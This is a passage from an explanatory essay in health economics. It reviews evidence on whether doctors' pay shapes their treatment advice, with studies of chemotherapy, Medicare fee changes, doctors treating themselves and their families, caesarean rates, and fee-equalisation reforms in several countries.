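Oncologists also changed which drugs they used, giving less carboplatin and paclitaxel, whose margins had fallen sharply, and somewhat more docetaxel, which was expensive. Expensive drugs earned them more under the new formula, because a 6 per cent markup is $120 on a drug that costs $2,000 but only $12 on one that costs $200. The switch began about a month before the new payments did, and Jacobson and Newhouse suggest that doctors were adjusting their stocks of drugs.

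So the same reform produced an income effect and a substitution effect. Oncologists earn much of their income from chemotherapy as a whole, and when it paid less, they gave more of it. They earn far less from any single drug, and they moved away from drugs that had become less profitable.

Medicare changed the formula for all oncologists at once, so the evidence for the overall increase rests on its timing. Two other changes might have contributed. Patients owed 20 per cent of a drug's price, so lower prices could have made them more willing to accept treatment. But Jacobson and Newhouse cite anecdotal evidence that doctors often did not collect this share when payments were generous, in which case patients may have paid more after the cut. Carboplatin had also recently lost its patent, which probably kept its margin above 6 per cent for some months, but nearly two-thirds of the increase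 was among patients whose treatment did not include it.

The rise in chemotherapy after the cut is evidence that oncologists' income influenced their advice, but it doesn't show whether their advice was better before or after the cut. If the additional patients benefited from chemotherapy, oncologists had previously been undertreating people like them.

### When higher fees bring more care

Other studies find the opposite of what Rice found, including one of a very similar reform. In 1997 Medicare merged its payment areas across the country, reducing them from 210 to 89. This raised fees in some counties, mostly rural, and lowered them in others. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, followed the effects using claims from 1993 to 2005 for a 5 per cent sample of Medicare patients. They allowed urban and rural areas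 to follow different trends. Rice's data covered too short a period to check for such differences. They also found no sign that care was already growing faster where fees were about to rise.

On average, 2 per cent higher fees led to 3 per cent more care. The response built up over several years and was clear in the third and fourth years after the merger, at about 4 per cent. The later estimate of 3 per cent is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

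Elective services such as cataract surgery and colonoscopy made up a third of all care but about two-thirds of the response to fees. The number of broken hips repaired did not change with fees at all. Clemens and Gottlieb attribute this to doctors' concern for their patients. Nobody benefits from having an unbroken hip repaired, so a doctor who gives any real weight to the patient's health won't do it for a higher fee. But many people could benefit a little from a cataract operation, and a small change in the fee can change which of them a doctor considers worth treating.

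The two sets of results imply very different budgets for an insurer. Clemens and Gottlieb estimate that a 2 per cent fee cut reduces Medicare's spending on the affected care by about 5 per cent, because the volume of care also falls. Federal budget forecasters assumed that doctors would recoup 30 to 50 per cent of a cut, so the same cut would save only 1 to 1.4 per cent. Clemens and Gottlieb could not establish whether care for privately insured patients rose or fell, so the effect on total health spending may have been different.

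Their result is better evidence than Yip's that fees matter, but weaker evidence of inducement, because a profit-seeking doctor with well-informed patients would also provide more of a service that pays better. Yip found that volume rose after a fee cut, which is harder to explain without an income effect.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The doctors in these studies lost very different amounts of income. In the counties where the 1997 merger lowered fees, the average cut was 1.5 per cent. The surgeons Yip studied lost much of the margin on an operation that made up a large part of their practice, and the oncologists lost most of the margin on the drugs they sold. The practices Nguyen and Derrick studied also responded only when the cuts were large.

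The McGuire–Pauly model accounts for a service's share of a doctor's income but not for the size of the fee cut, so a 1 per cent cut should move volume in the same direction as a 20 per cent cut. If only large losses make doctors induce more demand, the model needs an extra assumption to explain why. Doctors may not notice small losses, or they may find it unpleasant to start pressing patients but easier to continue once they have started.

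A large fee reform in Switzerland gives some support to this. *Physician Induced Demand and Financial Incentives* separates two responses to the reform. Doctors shifted from services that had become less attractive to those that had become more so. They also increased their consultations, especially after substantial losses of revenue. This increase in volume accounted for most of the change in total costs, and the shift between services for little of it. The oncologists responded similarly, substituting between individual services and showing an income effect across the practice as a whole.

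The length of the studies may also explain some of the disagreement. Surgeons can recommend more operations immediately, so Yip's comparison of two years could detect that response. Clemens and Gottlieb followed doctors for nine years after the merger, long enough for practices to buy equipment. If a practice spends half its revenue on the running costs of its services, a 2 per cent fee increase raises its margin by 4 per cent. Once it has installed a scanner, scanning one more patient adds little to its costs, so the margin on additional care is much higher. Clemens and Gottlieb suggest that such investment explains why they did not find that volume rose after fee cuts, as Rice and others had reported.

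In *Saving Lives or Saving Money?*, Chen and Lakdawalla (2015) found that among Medicare services whose fees had risen by about 50 per cent in a year, volume rose in half the cases and fell in the other half. They offer an explanation for the falls that doesn't involve induced demand, arguing that a doctor who cares about patients' finances recommends less of a service when it becomes more expensive for them. This should happen more often when patients are poor, when they pay a larger share of the bill and when the doctor's margin is low.

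On this account, a doctor might provide more care after a fee cut because his patients can now afford it. This could explain Rice's results, since Medicare patients paid part of the fee. It does not explain why Yip's private patients also received more bypasses, because the Medicare cut had not made their operations cheaper.

### Do doctors accept less treatment for themselves?

Researchers can also look for inducement by checking whether patients who are hard to mislead receive less care under fee-for-service. The most obvious such patients are doctors and their families.

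Bunker and Brown (1974) asked American doctors, lawyers, businessmen and ministers in the same county about their families' operations. The doctors' families had as much surgery as the others, or more. Bunker and Brown concluded that doctors must want more medical care for reasons the survey had not captured. As Johnson recounts, Hay and Leahy (1982) then took account of income, insurance and self-reported health and also found that doctors' families used more care.

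In a Swiss survey, Domenighetti and colleagues (1993) found the opposite. An average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have had one of seven major operations.

These contradictory results are hard to interpret because doctors differ from other people in more than medical knowledge. They may pay less for an operation, have better access to good surgeons or be healthier. They may also feel differently about treatment. Johnson mentions a survey by Ubel and colleagues (2011) in which doctors facing two hypothetical fatal illnesses wanted less intensive treatment for themselves than they would recommend to a patient, although they had nothing to gain financially from either answer.

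In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (2022), Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues report findings that make this problem more serious. They used Swedish records to check whether patients followed 63 medication guidelines. Treatment complied with the guidelines 54.4 per cent of the time among people without a doctor in the close family. The rate was 3.8 percentage points lower among otherwise similar doctors and their close relatives.

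The doctors' families complied less with the guidelines, so better information does not always move patients closer to the recommended treatment. The families may have known when a guideline did not suit their case, or they may have been overconfident. Swedish doctors do not generally earn money from the drugs they prescribe, so the gap does not suggest that they were exploiting other patients. Because doctors' treatment can differ from other people's without any financial motive, a researcher who finds such a gap under fee-for-service cannot attribute all of it to inducement. Researchers also cannot assume that the care doctors choose for themselves is best for other patients.

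### Does advice change when the doctor cannot profit?

Researchers can avoid comparing doctors with other people by training actors to present the same complaint to doctors. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) did this in China, where doctors had a financial incentive to prescribe drugs. Pairs of simulated patients visited the same doctor with the same flu-like symptoms, for which antibiotics are usually useless. One patient asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, and the other only described the symptoms. Johnson reports that prescription rates were 25 per cent higher for the patients who seemed uninformed.

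Health, income and insurance cannot explain this difference, because the patients were following a script. But as Johnson points out, a doctor may have taken the question to mean that the patient didn't want antibiotics. In that case, he would have been respecting a preference rather than giving up an attempt to mislead. Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) later ran an audit that removed the doctor's profit instead, and concluded that Chinese doctors overused antibiotics mainly because of their own incentives, not patients' requests.

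Varying the doctor's profit is a more direct test than varying the patient's knowledge. Without an experiment, this usually means comparing doctors who have a financial stake in a service with doctors who don't. Studies in Johnson's review find that doctors with a stake in scanners, surgery centres or specialist hospitals refer more patients for the services these provide. In Japan, where doctors sell the drugs they prescribe, Iizuka (2012) found that the markup influenced which drugs they chose.

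A doctor who sincerely believes in scanning will order more scans and also has more reason to buy a scanner, so owners may order more scans than other doctors even if profit doesn't influence them. Following the same doctors over time helps address this problem. One such study, which Clemens and Gottlieb cite, found that doctors ordered more MRI scans after acquiring a machine. But an on-site scanner also makes scans quicker and more convenient for patients, which could explain some of the increase.

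Fangwen Lu's *Insurance Coverage and Agency Problems in Doctor Prescriptions* (2014) isolated the effect of the profit motive through a field experiment in Chinese hospitals, where doctors could expect a share of what patients spent on drugs at the hospital. Lu asked doctors to prescribe for patients whose medical details she controlled. She varied whether the patient had insurance and whether the doctor could expect to profit, which depended on whether the patient planned to buy the drugs at the hospital or elsewhere.

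When the doctors expected a share of the spending, their prescriptions for insured patients cost 43 per cent more than those for uninsured patients. The gap largely disappeared when the doctors had nothing to gain, so Lu attributed it mainly to self-interest. A considerate doctor might also choose cheaper drugs for patients who have to pay for them and better ones for patients who don't, but he would do so whether or not he earned anything from the sale.

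This comes close to McGuire's definition of induced demand, because a doctor's honest opinion of the best drug for a patient should not depend on where the patient plans to buy it. The 43 per cent figure applies to a system in which doctors earned money directly from drug sales, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar figure where they don't.

The same reasoning can correct the comparison between doctors and other patients for differences in preference. If doctors merely dislike surgery, they should have fewer operations than other people under any payment scheme. If surgeons are also inducing demand among uninformed patients, the gap should be wider where surgeons earn more by operating. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 ordinary patients and 15 in 1,000 doctors have a certain operation under fee-for-service, compared with 18 and 16 under salary. The gap is five per 1,000 under fee-for-service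 and two under salary. The gap under salary may reflect the doctors' own preferences, which leaves three per 1,000 as an estimate of what fee-for-service adds for patients who know less. Johnson and Rehavi (2015) made a comparison of this kind among women giving birth.

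## Do caesarean rates follow doctors' pay?

Childbirth is a good setting for such a comparison. A pregnant woman will give birth around her due date by one of two methods, so a doctor's self-serving advice can change only the method. Johnson and Rehavi (2016) point out in *Physicians Treating Physicians* that a woman in labour can seldom get an independent second opinion. But she is conscious, so her own medical knowledge can affect what happens.

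The two methods also differ in pay. American doctors charged an average of $2,053 for a caesarean in 1989 and $1,492 for a vaginal birth, according to Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*. A caesarean often takes less of the doctor's time than a long labour, and the doctor can schedule it. It is a more difficult procedure, but a 1993 revision of a scale that measures doctors' work still rated a vaginal birth as more work overall. (Later Medicare scores that Johnson and Rehavi cite rank the caesarean higher.)

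In many births, it is unclear whether a caesarean is needed. In California, only one in ten first-time mothers has a scheduled caesarean. The rest attempt labour, and the obstetrician can recommend surgery at any point. Guidelines are clear about some conditions, such as a placenta that blocks the cervix, but vague about how long to wait when labour slows. Birth certificates and hospital records list the method of delivery, the complications and the mother's age, so economists can compare millions of births.

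Caesareans rose from 5.5 per cent of American deliveries in 1970 to 24 per cent in 1989, as Keeler and Brodie noted in *Economic Incentives in the Choice between Vaginal Delivery and Cesarean Section*.

### When there are fewer births

Between 1970 and 1982, births per 100 Americans fell by 13.5 per cent, from 1.84 to 1.59. Obstetricians earned about half of their income from obstetrics, so Gruber and Owings reasoned that the fall would have cost them almost 7 per cent of their income if they had not responded. Fewer births do not raise the fee for a caesarean, so a shift towards caesareans would be an income effect, meaning a response to lost earnings. A profit-seeking doctor with fully informed patients would not respond this way.

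The national trend is weak evidence on this question, because fetal monitoring and fear of lawsuits were also spreading in the 1970s. Gruber and Owings therefore compared changes within states. In Kansas, for example, births per head fell steeply and then recovered to above their 1970 level, while in North Carolina they fell until 1976 and stayed low. If lost income leads to caesareans, the caesarean rate should have risen more in states like North Carolina. They used hospital records of more than 250,000 births, accounted for the mother's age, previous caesareans and the type of hospital, and removed permanent differences between states and changes common to all states.

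A 10 per cent fall in births per head raised the caesarean rate by 0.97 percentage points. The estimate was 1.15 points for privately insured women, whose caesareans paid doctors the most, and 0.65 points for uninsured women, who often could not pay the bill. The difference between these groups was in the expected direction but imprecisely estimated.

Extra caesareans made up only about a tenth of the income that obstetricians lost when births fell, whereas the heart surgeons Yip studied made up 70 per cent of their loss. A 10 per cent fall in births cost an obstetrician about 5 per cent of income, or $9,700 out of the 1989 average of $194,300. A typical obstetrician delivered 168 babies a year, so the accompanying rise of one percentage point in the caesarean rate meant 1.7 more caesareans, worth $943 in extra fees. To recover the whole loss through caesareans alone, obstetricians would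 have had to raise the rate by about ten points.

Even so, profit alone does not easily explain the result. An obstetrician with fewer patients waiting gives up less income by attending a long labour, which should have made vaginal births more attractive.

The estimate barely changed when Gruber and Owings accounted for the possibility that the remaining births were riskier, using birth weights, newborn deaths and the share of first births in each state. But doctors recorded more fetal and maternal distress where births were falling, either because these births were riskier or because doctors needed a diagnosis that would justify surgery. The effect remained when Gruber and Owings compared births with the same recorded complications.

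Births fell more steeply in Taiwan, from 54 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 49 in 1996 to 34 in 2004. *Mind the information gap*, a study of 2.2 million Taiwanese births in those years, tried to separate doctors' motives from mothers' wishes, since women who have fewer children may be keener on a caesarean. It used the birth rate as a proxy for mothers' wishes and the previous year's number of obstetricians per 100 births as a proxy for doctors' loss of income. It then tested whether this loss affected caesareans more among ordinary women than among mothers who were doctors, doctors' relatives or high earners.

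The study found no extra caesareans among the less informed women. Taiwan's insurer audited claims and fined providers 100 times the amount of any false claim, which may have discouraged doctors from inventing medical reasons to operate. Obstetricians may instead have admitted more women for drugs that delay premature labour, a treatment without clear guidelines. But the increase in these admissions did not depend on how much the women knew, and it should have if doctors were inducing demand. Later childbearing and more fertility treatment may also have increased the need for these drugs.

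*Falling Birthrate and Rising C-section* (2025) examines a more recent drop in births, using New York hospital records from 2012 to 2022. Births had been falling by 1.11 per cent a year when the pandemic reduced them by a further 7.61 per cent, and they did not recover. Vaginal births accounted for most of the decline, and the evidence that the number of caesareans fell was weak.

That could mean obstetricians were replacing lost income, but the size of the change raises doubts. If a third of 1,000 births are caesareans and there are then 76 fewer vaginal births, the caesarean rate rises from 33.3 to 36.1 per cent. Gruber and Owings's estimate implies that a 7.6 per cent fall in births would raise the rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the number of caesareans did hold steady in New York, something else probably contributed. For instance, the women who put off having children may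 have been younger and at lower risk. The pandemic affected the whole state at once, so there was no unaffected group of New York mothers for comparison.

### When caesareans pay more

Unlike a fall in births, a higher fee for caesareans makes each operation more profitable, so its effect should be different. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999), in *Physician fees and procedure intensity*, studied this with 1988 to 1992 data from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They expected the substitution effect to outweigh the income effect, because Medicaid patients usually make up a smaller part of a doctor's practice than Medicare patients. They found that caesareans became more common where Medicaid paid a larger premium for them. According to Johnson and Rehavi, the caesarean rate rose by an estimated 0.7 percentage points for each additional $100.

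Grant (2009), in *Physician financial incentives and cesarean delivery*, repeated the analysis with the same data and method and found two problems. The more important was that fees and caesarean rates had followed similar trends for unrelated reasons. Suppose the caesarean rate in one state is already rising half a percentage point a year faster than elsewhere, and the state's Medicaid programme raises the premium by $100 over two years. A researcher who assumes that all states would otherwise have followed the same trend will attribute one percentage point of the increase to the fee. The original sample had also left out some births by mistake, and including them reduced the estimate further. Grant concluded that an additional $1,000, in dollars at the time he wrote, raised the rate by about one percentage point, a quarter of the original estimate.

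Alexander (2015), in *Does Physician Pay Affect Procedure Choice and Patient Health?*, reexamined the question using fee records she collected from the Medicaid offices of 36 states and Washington, D.C. From 1990 to 2008, the period they covered, Medicaid paid on average $135 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. Birth records from those years don't show which mothers were insured by Medicaid, so she predicted coverage from their characteristics.

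Among all mothers likely to be on Medicaid, she found no statistically significant effect. In counties where Medicaid covered many patients, an additional $100 raised the chance of a first caesarean by 0.6 percentage points, or 4 per cent. It had no effect on women who probably had private insurance, whose doctors did not receive the Medicaid fee. It also had no effect on women with a previous caesarean, because doctors at the time almost always operated on them again.

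The effect also disappeared in counties with a federal hospital, such as a military one, whose doctors earn salaries. This supports the idea that pay caused the response elsewhere. But only 43 per cent of births in those counties took place in the federal hospitals, so the effect should have shrunk by less than half. Its complete disappearance suggests that chance or some other difference between the counties also played a part.

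Alexander's most surprising result is that each additional $100 reduced deaths among these mothers' infants by about 6 per cent, with most of the benefit in high-risk pregnancies. Mothers likely to be on Medicaid had fewer first caesareans than privately insured mothers (14.9 against 21.4 per cent), although their pregnancies were riskier in many ways. She suggests that doctors had been operating on them too rarely, in which case the higher fee corrected undertreatment.

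The size of this benefit is hard to believe. Alexander's figures imply that about 1 per cent of these infants died in their first year. A 6 per cent reduction would mean six fewer deaths per 10,000 births from only 60 more caesareans, or one life saved for every ten extra operations. Borderline caesareans are unlikely to be that effective. Higher pay may also have made obstetricians more willing to accept Medicaid patients, though Alexander found only a small increase in prenatal visits, mostly among low-risk women. She had no data on the mothers' health, where much of the harm from unnecessary surgery would appear.

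Another weakness of comparing American doctors is that those who like to operate may seek out hospitals that pay fees and patients with generous insurance. In Canada, a single public insurer in each province covers everyone, and obstetricians earn mostly fees. *Physician Incentives and the Rise in C-sections* (Allin, Baker and colleagues, 2015) used differences in fees between provinces and over time to study almost five million births from 1994 to 2011. Doubling the fee for a caesarean relative to a vaginal birth raised the chance of a caesarean by 5.6 percentage points.

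The response came mainly from obstetricians. General practitioners, who depend less on deliveries for their income, did not react to the fees. The response was also stronger when the mother was over 34. Allin and colleagues suggest that this is because doctors have a greater information advantage over older mothers, whose risks are harder to judge.

These fee studies can't distinguish inducement from ordinary profit-seeking. Johnson and Rehavi's comparison addresses this by using differences in both what patients know and how hospitals earn their money.

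### Doctors as mothers

Johnson and Rehavi matched California birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed doctors. They limited the comparison to first births in families where at least one parent had a college degree, which left about 580,000 mothers, including 3,286 doctors. They also used Texas birth records, which list the parents' occupations and, in some years, the obstetrician.

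According to their abstract, mothers who were doctors had a caesarean rate about 10 per cent lower than comparable mothers, although the main estimates are 7 to 9 per cent. In California the gap was 2.1 percentage points, all of it from operations after labour had begun. Doctors were just as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance, so they did not simply dislike surgery.

The choice of hospital and obstetrician explained only a fifth to a quarter of the gap in caesarean rates between doctors and other mothers, though doctors may know which ones to avoid. In Texas, doctors had fewer caesareans than other women with the same obstetrician. Doctors in fields relevant to surgery or childbirth had a rate about four percentage points below that of other mothers, compared with one point for doctors in less relevant fields.

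The more revealing comparison is with hospitals owned by a large Californian health plan. The plan paid 95 per cent of its doctors a salary and rewarded medical groups that stayed under budget. It also paid the hospitals' costs, so it had a financial reason to prefer vaginal births. The table applies Johnson and Rehavi's adjusted differences to the actual caesarean rate among non-doctor mothers in other hospitals.

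| Where the mother gave birth | Other mothers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals, where caesareans usually paid more | 29.1% | 27.1% |
| Hospitals owned by the health plan | 24.2% | 27.7% |

Mothers who were not doctors had far fewer caesareans in the plan's hospitals than in other hospitals, whereas mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both. Inducement would produce this pattern, but a dislike of surgery among doctors would not, because in the plan's hospitals they had more caesareans than the other mothers.

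Only 520 of the doctors gave birth in the plan's hospitals, so the estimates there are imprecise. The gap between doctors and other mothers changed by 5.5 points from one setting to the other, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Women also chose their health plan, and doctors who joined this one may have differed from other members. Johnson and Rehavi checked for this and found that doctors and other mothers travelled similar distances to hospital and were equally likely to use the nearest one.

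Several other explanations fit part of the evidence. Doctors who give birth might avoid surgery because time off work costs them more, but self-employed women, who face a similar cost, had ordinary caesarean rates. Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out that obstetricians take more care with a colleague. That extra care would have to be unbilled, since hospital charges were slightly lower for doctors who gave birth than for other mothers.

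Outside the plan's hospitals, doctors and their babies also had fewer complications. For example, the infection rate was 4.5 per cent among all mothers, and 1.2 percentage points lower among doctors than among comparable mothers. This suggests that some of the other mothers' caesareans did them no good. In the plan's hospitals, however, mothers who were not doctors had more severe tears and more bleeding after birth than similar mothers elsewhere. Some of them may have needed the major surgery they avoided.

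### Convenience, lawsuits and mothers' wishes

An obstetrician earns little extra from an unnecessary caesarean. On the Medicare fees that Johnson and Rehavi use, a caesarean pays $369 more than a vaginal delivery, and they estimate that induced caesareans made up only about 1 per cent of doctors' income from deliveries. The time saved may be worth more than the extra fee, since six hours were worth $600 in the earlier example of an obstetrician with other patients waiting.

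Convenience is therefore partly a matter of pay, but doctors may also want to get home. Caesareans in Canada are less common at weekends, which could reflect doctors' convenience or when hospitals staff operating theatres for planned surgery. Allin and colleagues found very little evidence in earlier research that doctors operate to suit their schedules. Salaried doctors would like to get home too, so convenience alone does not easily explain the lower rate in the health plan's hospitals.

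Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for why caesarean rates vary with pay, though it could raise them everywhere. Canadian doctors bear little of the financial cost of being sued, yet Canada's caesarean rate averaged 23.7 per cent over the period Allin and colleagues studied. They also cite an American survey in which both salaried and fee-earning obstetricians tended to overestimate the risk of a lawsuit. Johnson and Rehavi found similar gaps in caesarean rates between mothers who are doctors and other mothers in California and Texas, although the two states have very different malpractice rules.

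Mothers' requests seem to account for few caesareans. In British Columbia, which monitors requests more closely than other provinces, about 2 per cent of caesareans were done at the mother's request without a medical reason. In Taiwan, the figure was between 5 and 6 per cent, but the true figure may be higher because the insurer paid the full cost only if the doctor recorded a medical need. Requests are also hard to separate from inducement, because a woman's wishes may come from what her doctor told her during pregnancy.

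Changes in medicine probably mattered more for the long-term rise. Mothers are older, and fertility treatment has led to more multiple births. Gruber and Owings report that American doctors delivered 12 per cent of breech babies (those lying bottom or feet first) by caesarean in 1970 and 80 per cent in 1984. Electronic fetal monitoring also gave doctors more warnings to act on. In three of four randomised trials, monitoring led to more caesareans without better results for the babies.

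### Do local habits matter more?

In 2013, caesarean rates in American states ranged from 22.4 per cent of births in Utah to 38.9 per cent in Louisiana. To find out whether such differences come from the mothers or the hospitals, Fischer, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Sources of Variation in C-Section Rates*, studied American hospitals that closed their obstetric units between 1989 and 2019. The closures led some mothers to give birth in counties with different caesarean rates.

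Suppose a county with a caesarean rate of 25 per cent loses its maternity unit, and its women start giving birth in a county with a rate of 35 per cent. If the counties differed only because their women had different risks or preferences, the displaced women's rate would stay at about 25 per cent. If the difference came from how the hospitals worked, their rate would rise to about 35 per cent. Fischer and colleagues found almost exactly the second result, with a mother's chance of a caesarean rising by about one percentage point for each point by which the new county's rate was higher.

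Differences in caesarean rates between counties come mostly from providers, but providers differ in much besides pay, such as training, staffing, hospital rules and the habits of colleagues. Axios' *Maternity ward closures' tradeoffs* (2024) describes research on doctors who moved to a hospital less than 20 miles away after their own unit closed. They then used caesareans and other aggressive interventions less often. Because the doctors were the same, this suggests that the hospital influences how they practise, whether through its norms or its finances.

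Robinson, Royer and Silver, in *Geographic Variation in Cesarean Sections in the United States*, found that doctors in counties with high caesarean rates performed more of them on women at every level of risk, and that mothers and babies in those counties had fewer complications. This is a correlation, but it makes it harder to assume that a high local rate is a sign of overtreatment, or that the county with the fewest caesareans gives the best advice.

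### How much does pay explain?

Researchers have estimated the contribution of pay to several differences in caesarean rates:

| Study | Difference to explain | Share that pay explains |
|---|---|---|
| Gruber and Owings | Rise in first caesareans in the United States, 1970–1982 | 16% from falling births, or 32% if the growing number of obstetricians is included |
| Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin | Gap between Medicaid and privately insured mothers, 1988–1992 | 50–75% |
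| The same, with Grant's smaller effect | The same gap | About 12–19% |
| Allin and colleagues | Canadian caesareans above 15% of births, 1994–2010 | 11% |

The 32 per cent figure is less reliable than the 16 per cent figure because obstetricians choose where to work. The third row is the second divided by four. The Canadian figure depends on a 15 per cent ceiling that the World Health Organization proposed in 1985. The organisation re-examined the ceiling in 2009 and concluded that it could not identify an ideal rate.

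Pay therefore probably accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of these differences, and a smaller share of the variation between places. At the rate Allin and colleagues estimated, fees could produce the gap between Utah and Louisiana only if a caesarean paid about 1.2 times as much as a vaginal birth in Utah and more than four times as much in Louisiana. The difference of almost five points between the health plan's hospitals and others is larger than most fee effects, but it reflects the hospital's incentives and whatever else the plan did differently, as well as the doctors' incentives.

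These estimates could be too low if pay also shapes local habits. Obstetricians might perform more caesareans when their incomes fall, and the higher rate might then become the normal standard of care, which courts use to judge malpractice. In that case, caesareans should rise when births fall but not come back down when births recover. Gruber and Owings looked for this pattern and found that obstetricians responded about equally to falls and rises in births.

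## Did fee reforms reduce caesareans?

If pay accounts for a tenth to a fifth of the differences in caesarean rates, paying the same for caesarean and vaginal births should lower the rate a little. Several insurers and governments have tried this, and others have used fixed prices, bonuses or penalties. *Financial and regulatory interventions to reduce unnecessary caesarean sections* (Zahroh, Hazfiarini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of 24 such interventions. Caesareans fell after 13 of them and rose after seven. Two made no difference and two had mixed results.

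This count is a poor guide to what worked. Nearly half the studies only compared caesarean rates before and after a reform, which can't separate its effect from other changes at the time. None was a randomised trial, and Zahroh and colleagues rated all the evidence as low or very low certainty. Many of the programmes also combined new payments with training, audits or free care, so the reforms that changed only the payment are better evidence about doctors' incentives.

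### Equal fees for both kinds of birth

In the 1990s a Californian Blue Cross insurance plan made its fees for caesarean and vaginal births equal. It cut the caesarean fee by 18 per cent and raised the vaginal birth fee by 3 per cent, according to *Fees equalization and Appropriate Health Care* (Barili, Bertoli and Grembi, 2020), a study of a later Italian reform. *Equalizing Physician Fees had Little Effect on Cesarean Rates* (Keeler and Fok, 1996) compared deliveries in the 12 months before the change with those in the 12 months after it, 11,767 in all. The relative price of a caesarean fell by 21 per cent, but the caesarean rate fell by only 0.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Even this drop apparently came from the departure of some doctors who had high caesarean rates but few patients in the plan.

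The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. If about a quarter of the births were caesareans and the births were evenly split between the two years, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.6 percentage points. The study also had no comparison group.

Citing Keeler and Fok's study, Zahroh and colleagues nevertheless write that raising the fee for a vaginal birth while lowering the fee for a caesarean "showed possible benefits" in the United States. Their conclusion may differ because they counted a reported reduction as a possible benefit even if the study gave no confidence interval, so a small drop could qualify. Later in the review, they credit three of the five simple payment reforms with possible reductions and leave this one out. Keeler and Fok's own reading is better, since they found no clear sign that doctors had changed how they practised.

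Taiwan made a much larger change in May 2005, when its national insurer raised the payment for a vaginal birth by about 80 per cent, to match the payment for a medically indicated caesarean. This raised a typical obstetrician's income by about 17 per cent, so obstetricians had no lost income to recover through extra operations. *Financial Incentives and Use of Cesarean Delivery* (2012) examined 51,085 births from 2003 to 2007. The caesarean rate, calculated from its case counts, was 32.9 per cent before the change, 33.6 per cent in the following year and 33.7 per cent after that.

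After adjusting for the mothers' age and risks and for the type of hospital, the study found a slight reduction, mostly in planned caesareans and from the second year onwards. Nearly everyone in Taiwan has the same insurance, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. *Financial incentives do not always work* (Lo 2008) found no effect of the equal fees. It did find fewer caesareans among second and later births when the insurer raised the fee for a vaginal birth after a previous caesarean. In their discussion, Zahroh and colleagues describe Taiwan's equal fees as effective, which is hard to reconcile with either study.

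Taiwan also changed what mothers paid. A woman who wanted a caesarean without a medical reason had to pay the difference between the fees for caesarean and vaginal births, about $400 to $520. Making the fees equal removed this charge, but a year later the insurer reintroduced one of about $475 to $700. Compared with the period before the fees were equal, the odds of a requested caesarean relative to a vaginal birth were 14 per cent lower during the free year and 8 per cent higher after the charge returned. This is the opposite of what we would expect if money had mattered much to mothers.

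### Lombardy's temporary fall

The best-designed study of equal fees is from Lombardy, an Italian region of about 10 million people. In 2005 the region raised its payment for an uncomplicated vaginal birth by €70, or 4.2 per cent, to match the payment for a caesarean. The payments went to hospitals, which paid their doctors salaries. As in Taiwan, the payment for a caesarean stayed the same, so hospitals had no lost income to make up.

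Barili and colleagues compared Lombardy with neighbouring Veneto, which kept paying its hospitals 58 per cent more for a caesarean. They used records of 716,445 weekday births from 2002 to 2008. Relative to Veneto, Lombardy's caesarean rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, or 2.5 per cent. Most of the avoided operations would have been on low-risk women, and complications did not increase. There was no effect at weekends, when caesareans are more likely to be emergencies, as expected if the reform changed only discretionary decisions.

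The published version of the study, *Fee equalization and appropriate health care* (Bertoli 2021), reports that caesareans fell by 2.6 per cent but returned to their initial level in about a year. Because the study compares only two regions, some other event in Lombardy or Veneto could also have caused such a small, brief change.

The reform was expensive for what it achieved. By the end of 2008, Lombardy had paid an extra €70 for each of 278,472 uncomplicated vaginal births, almost all of which would have been vaginal anyway. Barili and colleagues estimate that this avoided 3,364 caesareans, at about €5,800 each. The fall in caesareans was temporary, so the cost per avoided operation would have kept rising under the permanently higher payment.

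### One price for any birth

Some insurers pay a "blended" rate, a single price for a birth however the baby is delivered. Minnesota's Medicaid programme introduced one in 2009 for uncomplicated births, covering both hospital and clinician payments. *Cesarean Delivery Rates and Costs of Childbirth in a State Medicaid Program* (Kozhimannil, Graves and colleagues, 2018) compared Minnesota with six other states in the three years before the change and the three years after. Minnesota's caesarean rate was 22.8 per cent before the change. Relative to the other states, it then fell by 0.27 percentage points per quarter, or 3.24 points over 12 quarters.

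This is by far the largest effect among the reforms that changed only payment. Barili and colleagues cite it as a fall of 3.24 per cent, but it is 3.24 percentage points, or about 14 per cent of the original rate. The effect also grew over time, whereas Lombardy's disappeared. But the estimate is sensitive to the states' underlying trends. If these diverged by 0.1 percentage points per quarter for reasons other than the reform, the estimate would be wrong by 1.2 points after three years.

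Kozhimannil and colleagues found no significant effect on mothers' health overall, but Zahroh and colleagues, drawing on the same study, report a possible increase in heavy bleeding after birth. Longer labours or better recording could explain the increase.

Zahroh and colleagues conclude that changes to the payment system seem to work better than simply making fees equal. That conclusion depends partly on how they classify the reforms. Minnesota's blended rate pays the same for either kind of delivery, so for a doctor deciding whether to operate, it is an equal fee. Barili and colleagues group the blended rate with the reforms in California, Taiwan and Lombardy.

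The table compares the four results with the changes that Allin and colleagues' Canadian estimate would predict, based on 5.6 points for a doubling of the relative fee. For Minnesota, it uses Barili and colleagues' figures of a 12.2 per cent fee increase for vaginal births and a 33 per cent fee cut for caesareans.

| Reform | Extra payment for a caesarean before the reform | Predicted fall in the caesarean rate | Measured fall |
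|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1990s | About 26% | 1.5 points | 0.7 per cent, not significant |
| Taiwan, 2005 | About 80% | 4.5 points | Little or none |
| Lombardy, 2005 | About 4% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points, gone in about a year |
| Minnesota, 2009 | About 67% | 3.8 points | 3.2 points over three years |

The prediction is only a rough guide outside Canada, especially for Lombardy's salaried doctors. Still, if the price difference were the main influence, Taiwan should have had the largest fall in caesareans. Minnesota's result is more believable because it is close to the prediction, but other insurers can't count on repeating it because Taiwan's response to a similar change was much weaker.

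### Bundles and capitation

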